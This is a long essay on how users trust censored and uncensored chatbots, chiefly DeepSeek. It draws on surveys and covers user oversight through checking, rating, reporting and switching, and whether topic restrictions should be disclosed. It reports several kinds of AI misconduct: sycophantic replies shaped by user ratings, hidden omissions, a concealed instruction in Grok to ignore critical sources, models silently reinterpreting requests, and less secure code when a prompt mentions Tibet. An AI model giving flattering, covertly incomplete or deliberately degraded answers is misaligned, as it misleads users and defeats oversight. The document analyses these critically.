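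Readers can reasonably trust a newspaper's sports reporters but not its political editors, because they are different people. A chatbot's answers on both subjects come from the same trained model, so the newspaper is a good comparison only when a separate filter deletes the political answers.

Newspaper readers also have more opportunity than chatbot users to check the uncensored parts. They can compare a forecast with the next day's weather, or a match report with what they saw at the stadium, and learn how reliable each kind of article is. This may be why people could despise a paper's politics and still use its other pages. Chatbot users can check code by running it, but they can seldom check medical advice.

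## Surveys, interviews and usage: what people say and do

Russian readers left government-controlled news sites when political slant mattered and came back for other news, and some chatbot users divide their questions in a similar way. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang describe interviews with 20 regular users of AI tools in Shanghai between January and March 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese chatbots such as Doubao, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot to American ones. Many wanted their data to stay in China and some were proud to use a Chinese product, while technical reasons were rare.

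One graduate student used DeepSeek because she feared ChatGPT might pass her data to the US government. But she took complaints about her university to ChatGPT, "because at least then the Chinese government won't know what I said". Her choice depended on who might read her questions, so it does not show how much she believed either chatbot's answers.

A lawyer in his forties was more concerned with the answers. When he asked Chinese chatbots about their government's shortcomings, he got template-like replies that named no real flaws. He found ChatGPT more trustworthy because it gave him several specific criticisms. Qu and Wang describe his concern as a matter of epistemic trust, which is confidence that a system's answers are candid and complete. The student's worry was about procedural trust, which is confidence in the rules that govern a system, including data protection.

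The lawyer limited his criticism to "certain topics". A university student said more broadly that he did not fully trust Chinese AI because "sometimes it feels like it hides things". Neither mentioned medicine or programming, so it is unclear whether their doubts extended to those subjects. A product manager was happy to use DeepSeek for his daily work, but his reason was again the safety of company data.

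Interviews with twenty people from one city can show that some users split their questions between chatbots, but not how common this is. Qu and Wang also warn that ChatGPT may feel more authentic because it matches a user's idea of frankness rather than because it is closer to the truth. Many interviewees raised certain topics only with foreign chatbots. People who do this will rarely see a Chinese chatbot's restricted answers, and may gradually stop thinking about them.

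### After a wrong answer

More people have described how their trust changed after hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online between 6 December 2024 and 8 January 2025, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 49 per cent said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a small loss and 31 per cent a large one.

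Unchanged trust is hard to interpret because most participants (82 per cent) already knew about hallucinations, and someone who had always expected errors had little reason to trust the model less after seeing one. The 31 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the survey itself included an example of a hallucination. One participant who had not known about the problem wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another wondered whether to give up ChatGPT.

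These two people applied what they learned from one example to everything else. This was fairly reasonable, because a model can hallucinate on any subject, but a rule about Chinese politics gives much less reason to doubt earlier answers about cooking.

Some participants tied their trust to the stakes. About 11 per cent said they consciously adjusted it to the situation, and a quarter said they decided whether to check an answer based on how serious a mistake would be. One person trusted ChatGPT completely when an error would not matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. A model does not become less accurate just because a question is important, so this person seems to have been describing how sure they needed to be before relying on an answer. If so, people who check a restricted chatbot's medical advice but not its recipes may trust it equally on both.

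Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, asked 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the US what they did after receiving answers they considered deceptive. Just over half (54.1 per cent) carried on as before, 38.6 per cent used it less and 7.3 per cent stopped. The last figure is probably too low, because the study included only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. "Deceptive" was also a broad term, and the most common complaints were about oversimplified and outdated answers, which suggest incompetence more than an intention to mislead. The study therefore gives little idea of how people would react to discovering a deliberate political falsehood.

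### Trust in DeepSeek

Some representative surveys include questions that name DeepSeek. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) between 5 June and 15 July 2025 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. The report gives each chatbot's net trust, the percentage of people who trust it minus the percentage who distrust it. On average, ChatGPT scored +12, Google's Gemini +7 and DeepSeek -4.

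Only 20 per cent of people had heard of DeepSeek. Assuming only they gave an opinion of it, its net trust score among them was about -20. It scored +3 in Argentina, even though it has the same owner and operates under the same Chinese law there. People in Argentina tended to be more positive about AI in general, and none of the leading chatbots had a negative score there. National attitudes to AI can therefore make a censored chatbot look more or less trusted.

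The polling company Morning Consult has more recent figures for the United States. It asks people whether they trust a brand to "do the right thing". The table gives its March and April 2026 results for five brands, as reported in Laughlin (2026), *The AI Trust Report*. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Brand | Trust it a lot or some | No opinion | Trust it not much or not at all | Distrust among people with an opinion |
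|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 47% | 15% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 20% | 68% | 12% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 44% | 23% | 42% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 32% | 30% | 44% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 68% | 16% | 50% |

Perplexity, an American AI search company, is a useful comparison because just as many people had no opinion of it as of DeepSeek. Among those with an opinion, distrust of DeepSeek was about 12 points higher than distrust of Perplexity. Censorship may explain part of that gap, but so may Chinese ownership or worries about data. Distrust of DeepSeek is also not exceptional. After adjusting for how many people knew each brand, Laughlin ranks Elon Musk's xAI as the fifth most distrusted of about 3,200 brands, with DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta AI all in the top 55.

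The "do the right thing" question is also about a company's conduct, so someone could answer "not at all" for DeepSeek and still trust its model's answers to arithmetic questions.

International polls show a similar difference between how people judge ability and conduct. In June 2026, the British research firm Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Canada, Germany, Nigeria and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most people now thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust. People who distrust Chinese AI evidently do not always think it is incompetent.

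Results also depend on what people are asked to trust China with. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 and asked whom they trusted to regulate AI. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka among the places where people trusted China more than the US. Someone who trusts China to regulate AI might still not believe what DeepSeek says about Tiananmen.

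### Trust by topic and perceived political bias

People seem to judge AI differently depending on the subject. In the six countries surveyed by the Reuters Institute, half of those who had seen AI-generated answers in search results said they trusted them. But when asked to explain their view, many said they checked such answers elsewhere, especially on health and politics.

In Laughlin's survey of 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026, the share who expected AI to have a good effect on healthcare was 14 percentage points larger than the share who expected a bad one. For democracy and elections, the share expecting a bad effect was 16 points larger. The question was about AI's effect on society, so it is only indirect evidence of trust in answers. In the same survey, 29 per cent thought AI could be trusted "for only select tasks" and should be adopted slowly. That option combined two opinions,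 so people who trusted AI on a few tasks and wanted it adopted quickly had no suitable choice.

An American study of political slant covered chatbots available by late summer 2025, including DeepSeek. The researchers, among them Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, collected the chatbots' answers to contested questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, they showed the answers to a representative sample of Americans and asked whether each was slanted, and in which direction.

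Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, on average, people rated the answers from Google and DeepSeek as statistically indistinguishable from neutral. They rated OpenAI's as the most slanted, towards the left. DeepSeek's model censors Chinese politics but appeared balanced on American politics, which fits the evidence from the audits that its restriction is fairly narrow. This support is weak because the Chinese government has no obvious stake in questions such as whether Texas keeps the death penalty. The ratings also measured how the answers read, and an answer can seem balanced while leaving out important facts. They don't show whether people would have judged DeepSeek's answers more harshly after hearing about its censorship.

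### Using a chatbot without trusting it

Trust and use changed differently in the smart-home experiment, and something similar has happened among the American public. Laughlin reports that chatbot use rose from 31 per cent of adults in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026. The share who said they did not trust AI at all also grew, from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 36 per cent in May 2026.

Some adults appear to use chatbots despite having little or no trust in AI. In May 2026 a further 27 per cent said they trusted AI only a little, which brings the total with little or no trust to 63 per cent. Adding the 49 per cent who use chatbots gives 112 per cent, so at least 12 per cent of adults must be in both groups if both surveys describe the same population. The true figure could be much higher.

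The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 10 per cent of people in the Reuters Institute's global survey used chatbots for news each week in 2026, up from 7 per cent. Only 44 per cent of active users said they trusted AI-generated news.

Distrust keeps some people away from chatbots. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Among those who did not use chatbots, 45 per cent gave "I don't trust them to give accurate information" as a major reason. More cited worries about personal information (54 per cent) or a lack of interest (60 per cent). Respondents could give several major reasons, so these figures don't show how many would start using chatbots if they trusted the answers.

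Of the people who used chatbots, 42 per cent said they sometimes did so for medical advice, which is about one in five of all adults. Their motives may have little to do with accuracy. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked about health uses in a survey between 22 and 28 June, 55 per cent of those asked said they used chatbots to get health information quickly, 43 per cent to get it at little or no cost, and 35 per cent to find out about things they were uncomfortable discussing. The transplant patient in China had similar motives.

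Users can make up for low trust in a model by checking its answers, but they may do this less often than they say. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38 per cent said they always verified what a model told them, 51 per cent selectively and 11 per cent never. Some who said they always checked also admitted that they accepted the model's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues also cite an index by the consulting firm EY, in which only 27 per cent of users in Germany checked AI-generated content.

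### How many people use Chinese models

Censorship has not stopped Chinese models from spreading around the world. According to ChinaFile, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese developer Z.AI were consistently among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering many companies' models, in the second half of 2025. The American investment firm a16z's list of the 50 generative AI phone apps with the most monthly users in August 2025 included 22 Chinese apps, 19 of which had most of their users outside China. Not all of these were chatbots, so the list probably overstates how many people ask Chinese models for information.

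Estimates of how many American businesses use Chinese models vary widely. A partner at a16z said that 80 per cent of the start-ups that approached his firm were using a Chinese open model. But Ramp, a financial services company with more than 50,000 American business customers, estimated that only 0.1 per cent of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because start-ups seeking investment are not typical businesses, and Ramp's estimate leaves out businesses that download a model and run it on their own machines without a subscription.

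The evidence on individual Americans is better. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 adult users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the results to match the population of American AI users. The table shows how many had heard of each of four assistants, had used it in the past month, and used it for most of their tasks. The last column is calculated from the first two.

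| Assistant | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant | Users as a share of those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 87% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% | 81% |
| Perplexity | 46.8% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | 9.7% | 0.6% | 22% |

Nearly one in ten AI users had used DeepSeek in the past month, but hardly any made it their main assistant. Perplexity's figures are almost identical, so DeepSeek's may not reflect distrust. Competition from much larger rivals may be enough to explain why so few people depend on either. Censorship could still have put some people off DeepSeek if its low price attracted about as many others.

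The East Asia Forum article mentioned earlier argues the opposite, that censorship has damaged adoption. IANS's summary of it, *Chinese AI Models Distrusted Over Censorship* (2026), reports that DeepSeek's downloads fell by almost 80 per cent, from 171 million to 35 million. Censorship is unlikely to be the main cause, because journalists reported DeepSeek's refusals within days of its rise to fame in January 2025, while downloads were still high. New downloads also tend to fall once the most interested people have installed an app, even if they all keep using it.

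### Why adoption does not prove trust

Price is the simplest reason to use a model one does not fully trust. One Reddit user quoted by ChinaFile dismissed Tiananmen and Taiwan and wanted "an equally good or superior product for cheaper". This user may have decided that the censorship is irrelevant to their work or that the saving is worth some risk, and would choose DeepSeek in either case.

Open weights let people avoid some of what they distrust. In *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, Jiang reports that 71 per cent of American respondents and 87 per cent of those in the European Union were willing to use Chinese models, according to a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 AI users by the consultancy Artificial Analysis. However, more than half of the American and European respondents would do so only if the model ran on computers outside Chinese control. Running it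 there protects their data and avoids some of the censorship. Perplexity went further and released a version of R1 that it said it had modified to remove the censorship, and people who chose this version did so partly because of that change.

Some users do not know about the restriction, or which model they are using. Most people in the Reuters Institute's survey had not heard of DeepSeek. Companies such as Airbnb build Qwen into their own services, where a customer may see only the company's name. In October 2026, CBS News publicised Qwen's silence about Tiananmen Square, but the news could not affect a traveller's trust in answers about a booking unless they knew that Qwen was involved.

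Many uses are also far removed from politics. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics networks and robots. A manager who uses Qwen to plan deliveries will probably never ask it about Hong Kong. The manager can also see whether the parcels arrive on time, which is much better evidence of how well the model plans than its political answers are.

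### What a correlation can show

A survey could ask people whether they know about DeepSeek's censorship and whether they trust its medical answers. Even if those who knew trusted the answers less, the knowledge might not be the reason.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 respondents are wary of China. Of these, 400 know about DeepSeek's censorship, because they pay attention to bad news about China. Only 100 of the other respondents know about it. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the wary respondents and 70 per cent of the others trust DeepSeek on medicine, and that knowing about the censorship doesn't change either percentage.

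| | Know about the censorship | Do not know | Trust DeepSeek on medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary of China | 400 | 100 | 30% |
| Not wary of China | 100 | 400 | 70% |

Among the 500 people who know about the censorship, 120 of the wary and 70 of the others trust DeepSeek's medical answers, or 38 per cent in all. Among the 500 who do not know, 62 per cent do. The survey would show a gap of 24 points even though knowing about the censorship had no effect on anyone's trust. Researchers who also asked about attitudes to China could compare people with the same attitude, and would find no difference between those who know and those who do not, but they can make such comparisons only for causes they have measured.

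Distrust can also come first, because people who already distrust a chatbot may look for reasons to. Zou found that 54 per cent of people who knew of ChatGPT but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, and that the figure was 24 points higher among its users. Using ChatGPT may have made people trust it, or people who trusted it may have been more likely to start using it. Zou points out that a survey taken at one time cannot separate these two explanations.

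In the Reuters Institute's data, 46 per cent of people who trusted AI search answers regularly clicked through to the sources, compared with 20 per cent of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to check answers they doubted, those who distrusted the answers should have clicked more. Perhaps people who trust an answer want to read more about the subject, or checking the sources has reassured them.

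Surveying the same people before and after they learned about a restriction would give better evidence, because their general attitudes to China would probably change little in between. But this would not isolate the effect of the restriction if other bad news came out at the same time. Reports of DeepSeek's censorship appeared within weeks of government bans over data security, so someone whose trust fell during those weeks could have been reacting to either.

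## What this means for oversight that relies on users

Developers test their models before release, but they can examine only a small share of the answers a popular chatbot gives afterwards, so catching faults depends partly on users. Users can check an answer before relying on it, rate it, report a problem or switch to another model. A known restriction affects these four actions differently, and a loss of trust may improve one without improving the others.

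### Checking answers

Suppose that checking a programming answer takes five minutes and reveals any error, while an error missed at this stage takes 25 minutes to repair later. Checking is then worthwhile if the answer has more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. In the worked example in the theory section, a refusal lowered expected reliability in other domains from 84 to 77 per cent. The chance of an error therefore rose from 16 to 23 per cent, which is enough to make checking worthwhile.

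A small loss of trust after the refusal can improve oversight on moderately important questions. It should make little difference when an error would waste only ten minutes, since checking is not worthwhile even after the refusal, or when a patient could lose a kidney, since the patient should check even without it.

Doubting an answer does not always lead people to check it, though. Americans who read that ChatGPT leaned against their party argued with it more, but users who argue only compare an answer with what they already believe. These Americans were also more likely to keep beliefs that most economists reject.

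Users also often accept answers without checking them. Nahar and colleagues cite a study in which an AI persona invented answers to 52 per cent of the questions it could not answer, and users accepted the invented answer more than half the time. In their own refusal experiment, people with a strong need for definite answers were worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They also judged refusing systems more harshly, so the users most annoyed by refusals may be among the least able to check the answers they get.

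A chatbot can make its claims easier to check by linking each one to its source, as the World Bank's assistant does. But Karnatak and colleagues cite earlier research in which many of the links provided by language models only partly supported the claim. If users take a link as proof, they may trust the claim more without checking it.

### Rating answers

Many chatbots let users mark a reply with a thumb up or down, or choose between two replies. A developer can train a second program to predict these ratings, then adjust the model to write replies that the program scores highly. The model learns to write the kinds of replies that users liked, whether or not they are true.

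Suppose a developer used the satisfaction ratings from the refusal experiment as the only reward in training: about 3.8 for a correct answer, 3.0 for a false one and 1.2 for an unexplained refusal. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

3.0 + 0.8p.

A guess earns an expected user rating of at least 3.0. A refusal earns 1.2, or 1.9 with an explanation in the group that liked explanations best. To maximize its ratings, the model should therefore guess even when it is certain to be wrong. Users would have to give refusals an average of 3.4 to make it abstain whenever it was less than half sure.

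OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks no answer above a wrong one, unlike the participants in the experiment. A developer that followed users' ratings alone would therefore train its model to break this rule, but in practice developers also use expert ratings and automatic tests. The participants also lost nothing by accepting a false answer, so they had less reason to value a refusal than someone asking about a medicine would.

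OpenAI has had a similar problem with flattery. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within days, partly because users complained publicly. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Developers can also train a model to refuse too much. Nahar and colleagues describe a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers when it answered, but refused 57 per cent of the answerable questions.

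If users mark down a model's medical answers because they dislike its political censorship, their ratings become a less accurate measure of the quality of those answers. The effect is small when users choose between two answers from the same model, because the dislike applies equally to both, but larger when they compare rival models by name. A website can avoid most of the problem by hiding the models' names until users have voted.

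A bad rating for a refusal is also hard to interpret. The developer learns that the user was unhappy, but not whether the rule was wrong, the model misapplied it or the user wanted something dangerous. Developers who respond to ratings could also move from open restrictions to hidden ones, because people liked vague replies much better than refusals.

### Reporting problems

Users have sometimes found faults that companies' own tests missed. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studies cases in which ordinary people noticed harmful behaviour in a system they used, drew attention to it and tested explanations together. In one case, in 2020, Twitter users noticed that automatically cropped picture previews seemed to favour white faces over black ones, and they posted pairs of faces to test this. Twitter ran its own analysis and later moved away from automatic cropping.

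In *End-User Audits*, Lam and colleagues (2022) gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining software that detects toxic comments. Within half an hour, participants found problems that professional auditors had already identified and others that had received little attention, such as the software's failure to flag veiled hatred.

Anyone using Twitter could compare a cropped picture with the original, but chatbot users often can't check an answer this way. An open refusal is also easy to notice and reproduce, but users can spot a hidden omission only if they already know what the answer should contain.

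A large number of users can partly make up for this. Suppose only one in 10,000 people who get a distorted answer would notice and report it. If 50,000 people ask the question, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or more than 99 per cent. If 500 people ask, the chance is about 5 per cent. Reporting can therefore work well for popular questions even if almost everyone trusts the answers, but it gives little protection to people who ask unusual questions.

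Someone still has to separate the correct reports from the mistaken ones. If one user in 1,000 mistakenly reports an accurate answer as distorted, a developer that receives 50,000 questions of each kind will get about five correct reports and 50 mistaken ones. Publicity about a restriction might double both numbers, which would give the developer more work but no better evidence. Publicity helps more if it also includes ways for users to test a suspicion, such as asking the same question in another language or asking another model.

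Visible reasoning can also help users find restrictions. In February 2025, users of Grok found in its displayed reasoning an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee for the change and said the company had reversed it once users pointed it out. The researchers who audited DeepSeek also used visible reasoning to find what its answers left out. OpenAI shows users of its reasoning models at most a summary, partly because the full text may contain material that breaks its rules and partly for competitive reasons.

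A report also needs to reach someone able and willing to act on it. xAI did not want to defend the instruction. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to give users a way to complain, but the law discourages those providers from correcting an answer that leaves out the Tiananmen massacre. Journalists, outside researchers and foreign regulators are better able to use a report of that omission.

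### Leaving for another model

Users who cannot change a restriction can switch to another product. OpenAI relies on this when it gives companies that build products on its models broad freedom to set their own rules. It expects companies that restrict their users too much to be "less competitive in an open market".

This works only if users know about the restriction, have an alternative and can tell which model they are using. The last condition often fails. In one example in the Spec, a company has told the model not to reveal that it is GPT-4. When the user asks, OpenAI recommends the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." A customer who switched from Fred to another company's chatbot might get the same model under a different name.

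Alternatives may also share the restriction. A user in China who switches from one domestic chatbot to another is still using one covered by the same law. Users elsewhere have more choice, but they may accept a restriction that rarely affects them, as many DeepSeek users evidently do.

Leaving can also weaken the other channels. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the customers who care most about quality often leave first, which deprives a firm of its most useful critics. The Shanghai lawyer who found Chinese chatbots evasive about their government could recognise a bad political answer. If people like him take their political questions to ChatGPT, fewer of the remaining users will notice what the Chinese chatbots omit. The companies that run those chatbots would see only that they had lost some traffic, and might not know why.

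### Should restrictions be open?

Each form of user oversight works better when restrictions are disclosed. A user who knows that a chatbot avoids a topic can look that topic up elsewhere, report a refusal that seems mistaken, or choose another model. If the restriction is hidden, the user may do none of these things and may rate the incomplete answer highly.

Developers have a reason to hide restrictions, however, because users don't lose trust over an omission they don't notice. A company that discloses its restrictions may look worse than a competitor that has the same ones but doesn't disclose them. Disclosure rules that apply to every company would remove this disadvantage.

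One objection to being open about a restriction is that users may assume the model answers freely on everything else. Similarly, warnings on some false headlines made readers more willing to share false headlines that had no warning.

Concealing restrictions doesn't prevent this mistake. Suppose a developer restricts two topics. If it discloses only one, users may become slightly too confident in the model's answers on the other, but if it discloses neither, they are likely to be too confident in its answers on both. The objection therefore supports complete disclosure more than secrecy.

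A complete list would make the users' inference correct. When OpenAI updated the Spec in February 2025, it said the new version was meant to cover every reason it intended its models to refuse. Users can also test such a statement, because a single refusal that fits none of the published reasons is evidence of either a fault or an undisclosed rule. A silent omission would still be hard to find, but the developer could no longer defend it by saying it had never promised a complete list.

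Secrecy has a stronger justification when a refusal would reveal dangerous information. Suppose someone has a recipe for a chemical weapon with one uncertain step and asks a chatbot about several versions of that step. If the chatbot refuses only when the version is correct, the person learns which version is correct. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI therefore wants the model to answer as if it did not know, and in the sample reply the model says it is unaware of any such use of the chemicals. OpenAI openly describes this as a lie of omission, which it otherwise considers worse than a refusal.

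If a model sometimes hides a restriction by pretending not to know, users have slightly less reason to believe it when it says it doesn't know about a rare drug interaction. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely uncommon in normal use, so the loss of trust should be small. A developer could often avoid the lie by having the model refuse every question of that type, whether the user's guess is right or wrong, so that a refusal would reveal nothing about the recipe. But the model would then refuse more harmless questions from students and chemists.

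The same argument does not justify hiding a political restriction. Anyone who asks about Tiananmen already knows of it, so a refusal reveals the restriction but no dangerous knowledge.

### What developers promise

In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the reasons for them. It promises to disclose more when it changes that behaviour significantly, for example because of a local law. These commitments cover ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but does not require them to.

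OpenAI also tells its models not to avoid a subject just because it is controversial, and uses Tiananmen Square as the example. It marks two replies as violations. One is an open refusal, identical to the message DeepSeek's users saw. The other hides the restriction by describing the square's monuments and national celebrations but leaving out the massacre. But the rule is only a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, so a business can override it in its own product.

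OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) added a commitment never to use system messages, the background instructions that users do not normally see, to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Seven months later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

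The revision seems to have left the main promises in place. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red line" principles unchanged, including the commitment to disclose changes that result from local laws. The promises describe what OpenAI intends, and the company acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec.

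The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is stricter about concealed refusals. By default, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Businesses that build on Claude cannot switch this off. Claude also should not give a deliberately weakened answer while implying that it is doing its best. If Claude follows these rules, a user would learn that a restriction exists but might not learn whether it came from Anthropic, a law or the business running the service.

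Users may not notice when a published rule affects them. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would start sending some sensitive conversations to different models. Later that month, users noticed that it had switched some emotional conversations from the model they had chosen to another one, though the switch was not obvious in the conversation itself. After complaints, the head of ChatGPT explained that the system decided message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a user who had not noticed the switch would have had no reason to ask.

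In that case, which model answered depended on the subject. Someone who had tested ChatGPT on programming and found it reliable could have received an answer about their distress from a model they had never tested.

### What laws require

Current laws do little to make developers tell the public about topic restrictions. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to document what their models can and can't do, but mainly for regulators and businesses that build on them. Neither rule requires a company to tell users that its chatbot avoids a particular subject.

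The EU's Digital Services Act is closer in purpose. It requires online platforms to explain their content rules and usually to give a reason when they remove a user's post. These duties protect what users publish, but a chatbot that leaves a fact out of its own answer isn't removing a user's post.

A US executive order of July 2025 set standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality for language models that federal agencies buy. Vendors can meet the neutrality standard partly by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. This disclosure helps the agencies as customers, but the order gives the public no equivalent right to see the documents.

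China's 2023 measures call in general terms for more transparency but do not require a public list of forbidden subjects. Publishing such a list would be awkward for the authorities because it would have to name the events they want people to forget.

Ordinary consumer law may give voluntary promises some force. American law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that claimed to publish all its restrictions but secretly enforced others could face a claim for misleading its customers. The company could avoid that risk by promising nothing, which is a weakness of leaving disclosure to developers.

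### Stating the scope and the reason

A chatbot could tell users exactly what a restriction covers and why it exists. In one example in the Spec, a user asks why ChatGPT will not help write erotica. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the model attributes the refusal to company policy, mentions that the policy may change and offers help with other parts of the story. OpenAI counts a bare "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation.

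This proposal has the best theoretical support, since a user who knows that a rule caused the poor political answers has less reason to doubt the medical ones. The World Bank assistant's explanations when it declined to answer also seemed to help users understand its limits. But nobody has yet shown that such a statement reduces the loss of trust after political censorship.

The reason given to the user has to be true, and a model may not be a reliable source for it. Li and colleagues found that models' announcements often did not match their behaviour, for example when a model announced a refusal and then did what the user had asked. Models can also reinterpret a request as a harmless one without telling the user. About 2 per cent of the requests in the study ended in an error that indicated a safety filter had blocked them, with no explanation. It would be safer for the service to record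 and display which rule or filter acted than to let the model compose a plausible reason afterwards.

Some developers could not use this method honestly. A Chinese company is unlikely to display a message saying that the law forbids it from describing a massacre. Outside audits of such services will remain a better source of information about the restriction than the services themselves.

### Showing reliability by domain

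Developers could publish separate test results for medicine, law, programming and politics, so that users no longer have to guess how well a model does in medicine from its political refusals. Nahar and colleagues cite research suggesting that factuality scores can help people judge a model's answers.

A score for a whole domain can still mislead. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of common medical questions and 70 per cent of questions about transplants. If four-fifths of the test questions are common ones and the rest are about transplants, the medical score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70, or 90 per cent. A transplant patient who relied on that score would overestimate the model's accuracy on transplant questions by 20 points. A single score for code can mislead too, since mentioning Tibet in the prompt made DeepSeek's programs less secure.

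Testers would also need to count refusals separately. If a label showed only the share of wrong replies, a developer could improve its score by blocking difficult subjects. Such a label would have made BaiChuan look better than it should, because it refused most questions about Chinese politics. Omissions are harder to count because testers have to decide what a complete answer contains.

Few users would probably see scores in a published table, and putting scores in the conversation would change how chatbots usually talk. OpenAI currently prefers its models to use phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages unless someone asks for numbers. A short warning on topics where independent tests found poor results may be more practical than a score on every answer. Developers should not run those tests alone, since they could choose questions that favor their own models.

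### Giving separate functions separate identities

The third idea is to present a chatbot's functions as different assistants, perhaps one for medicine and another for news. The smart-home experiment gives little reason to think this would protect trust in the chatbot's medical answers, since distrust did not spread in that experiment even when every room used the same voice.

Separate identities make sense for AI assistants with separate functions. The World Bank's assistant draws on a fixed library, and Karnatak and colleagues found that people used it as a specialised source of evidence. Its record in that role is weak evidence about a general chatbot with a different model and different sources, so users are right to judge the two independently.

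Giving one model two names would mislead users. If a medical assistant and a news assistant shared the same training, a deliberate falsehood from one would be a good reason to examine the other, but users would be less likely to do so if the two had different names. The developer would have protected its reputation by hiding a possible common cause of falsehoods in both.

A more honest use of this idea would be to tell users when a separate filter has removed an answer, as when DeepSeek's answer on Tiananmen vanished. Users could then complain about the filter and judge the model's medical answers on other evidence, while remembering that some of DeepSeek's restrictions are in the model too.
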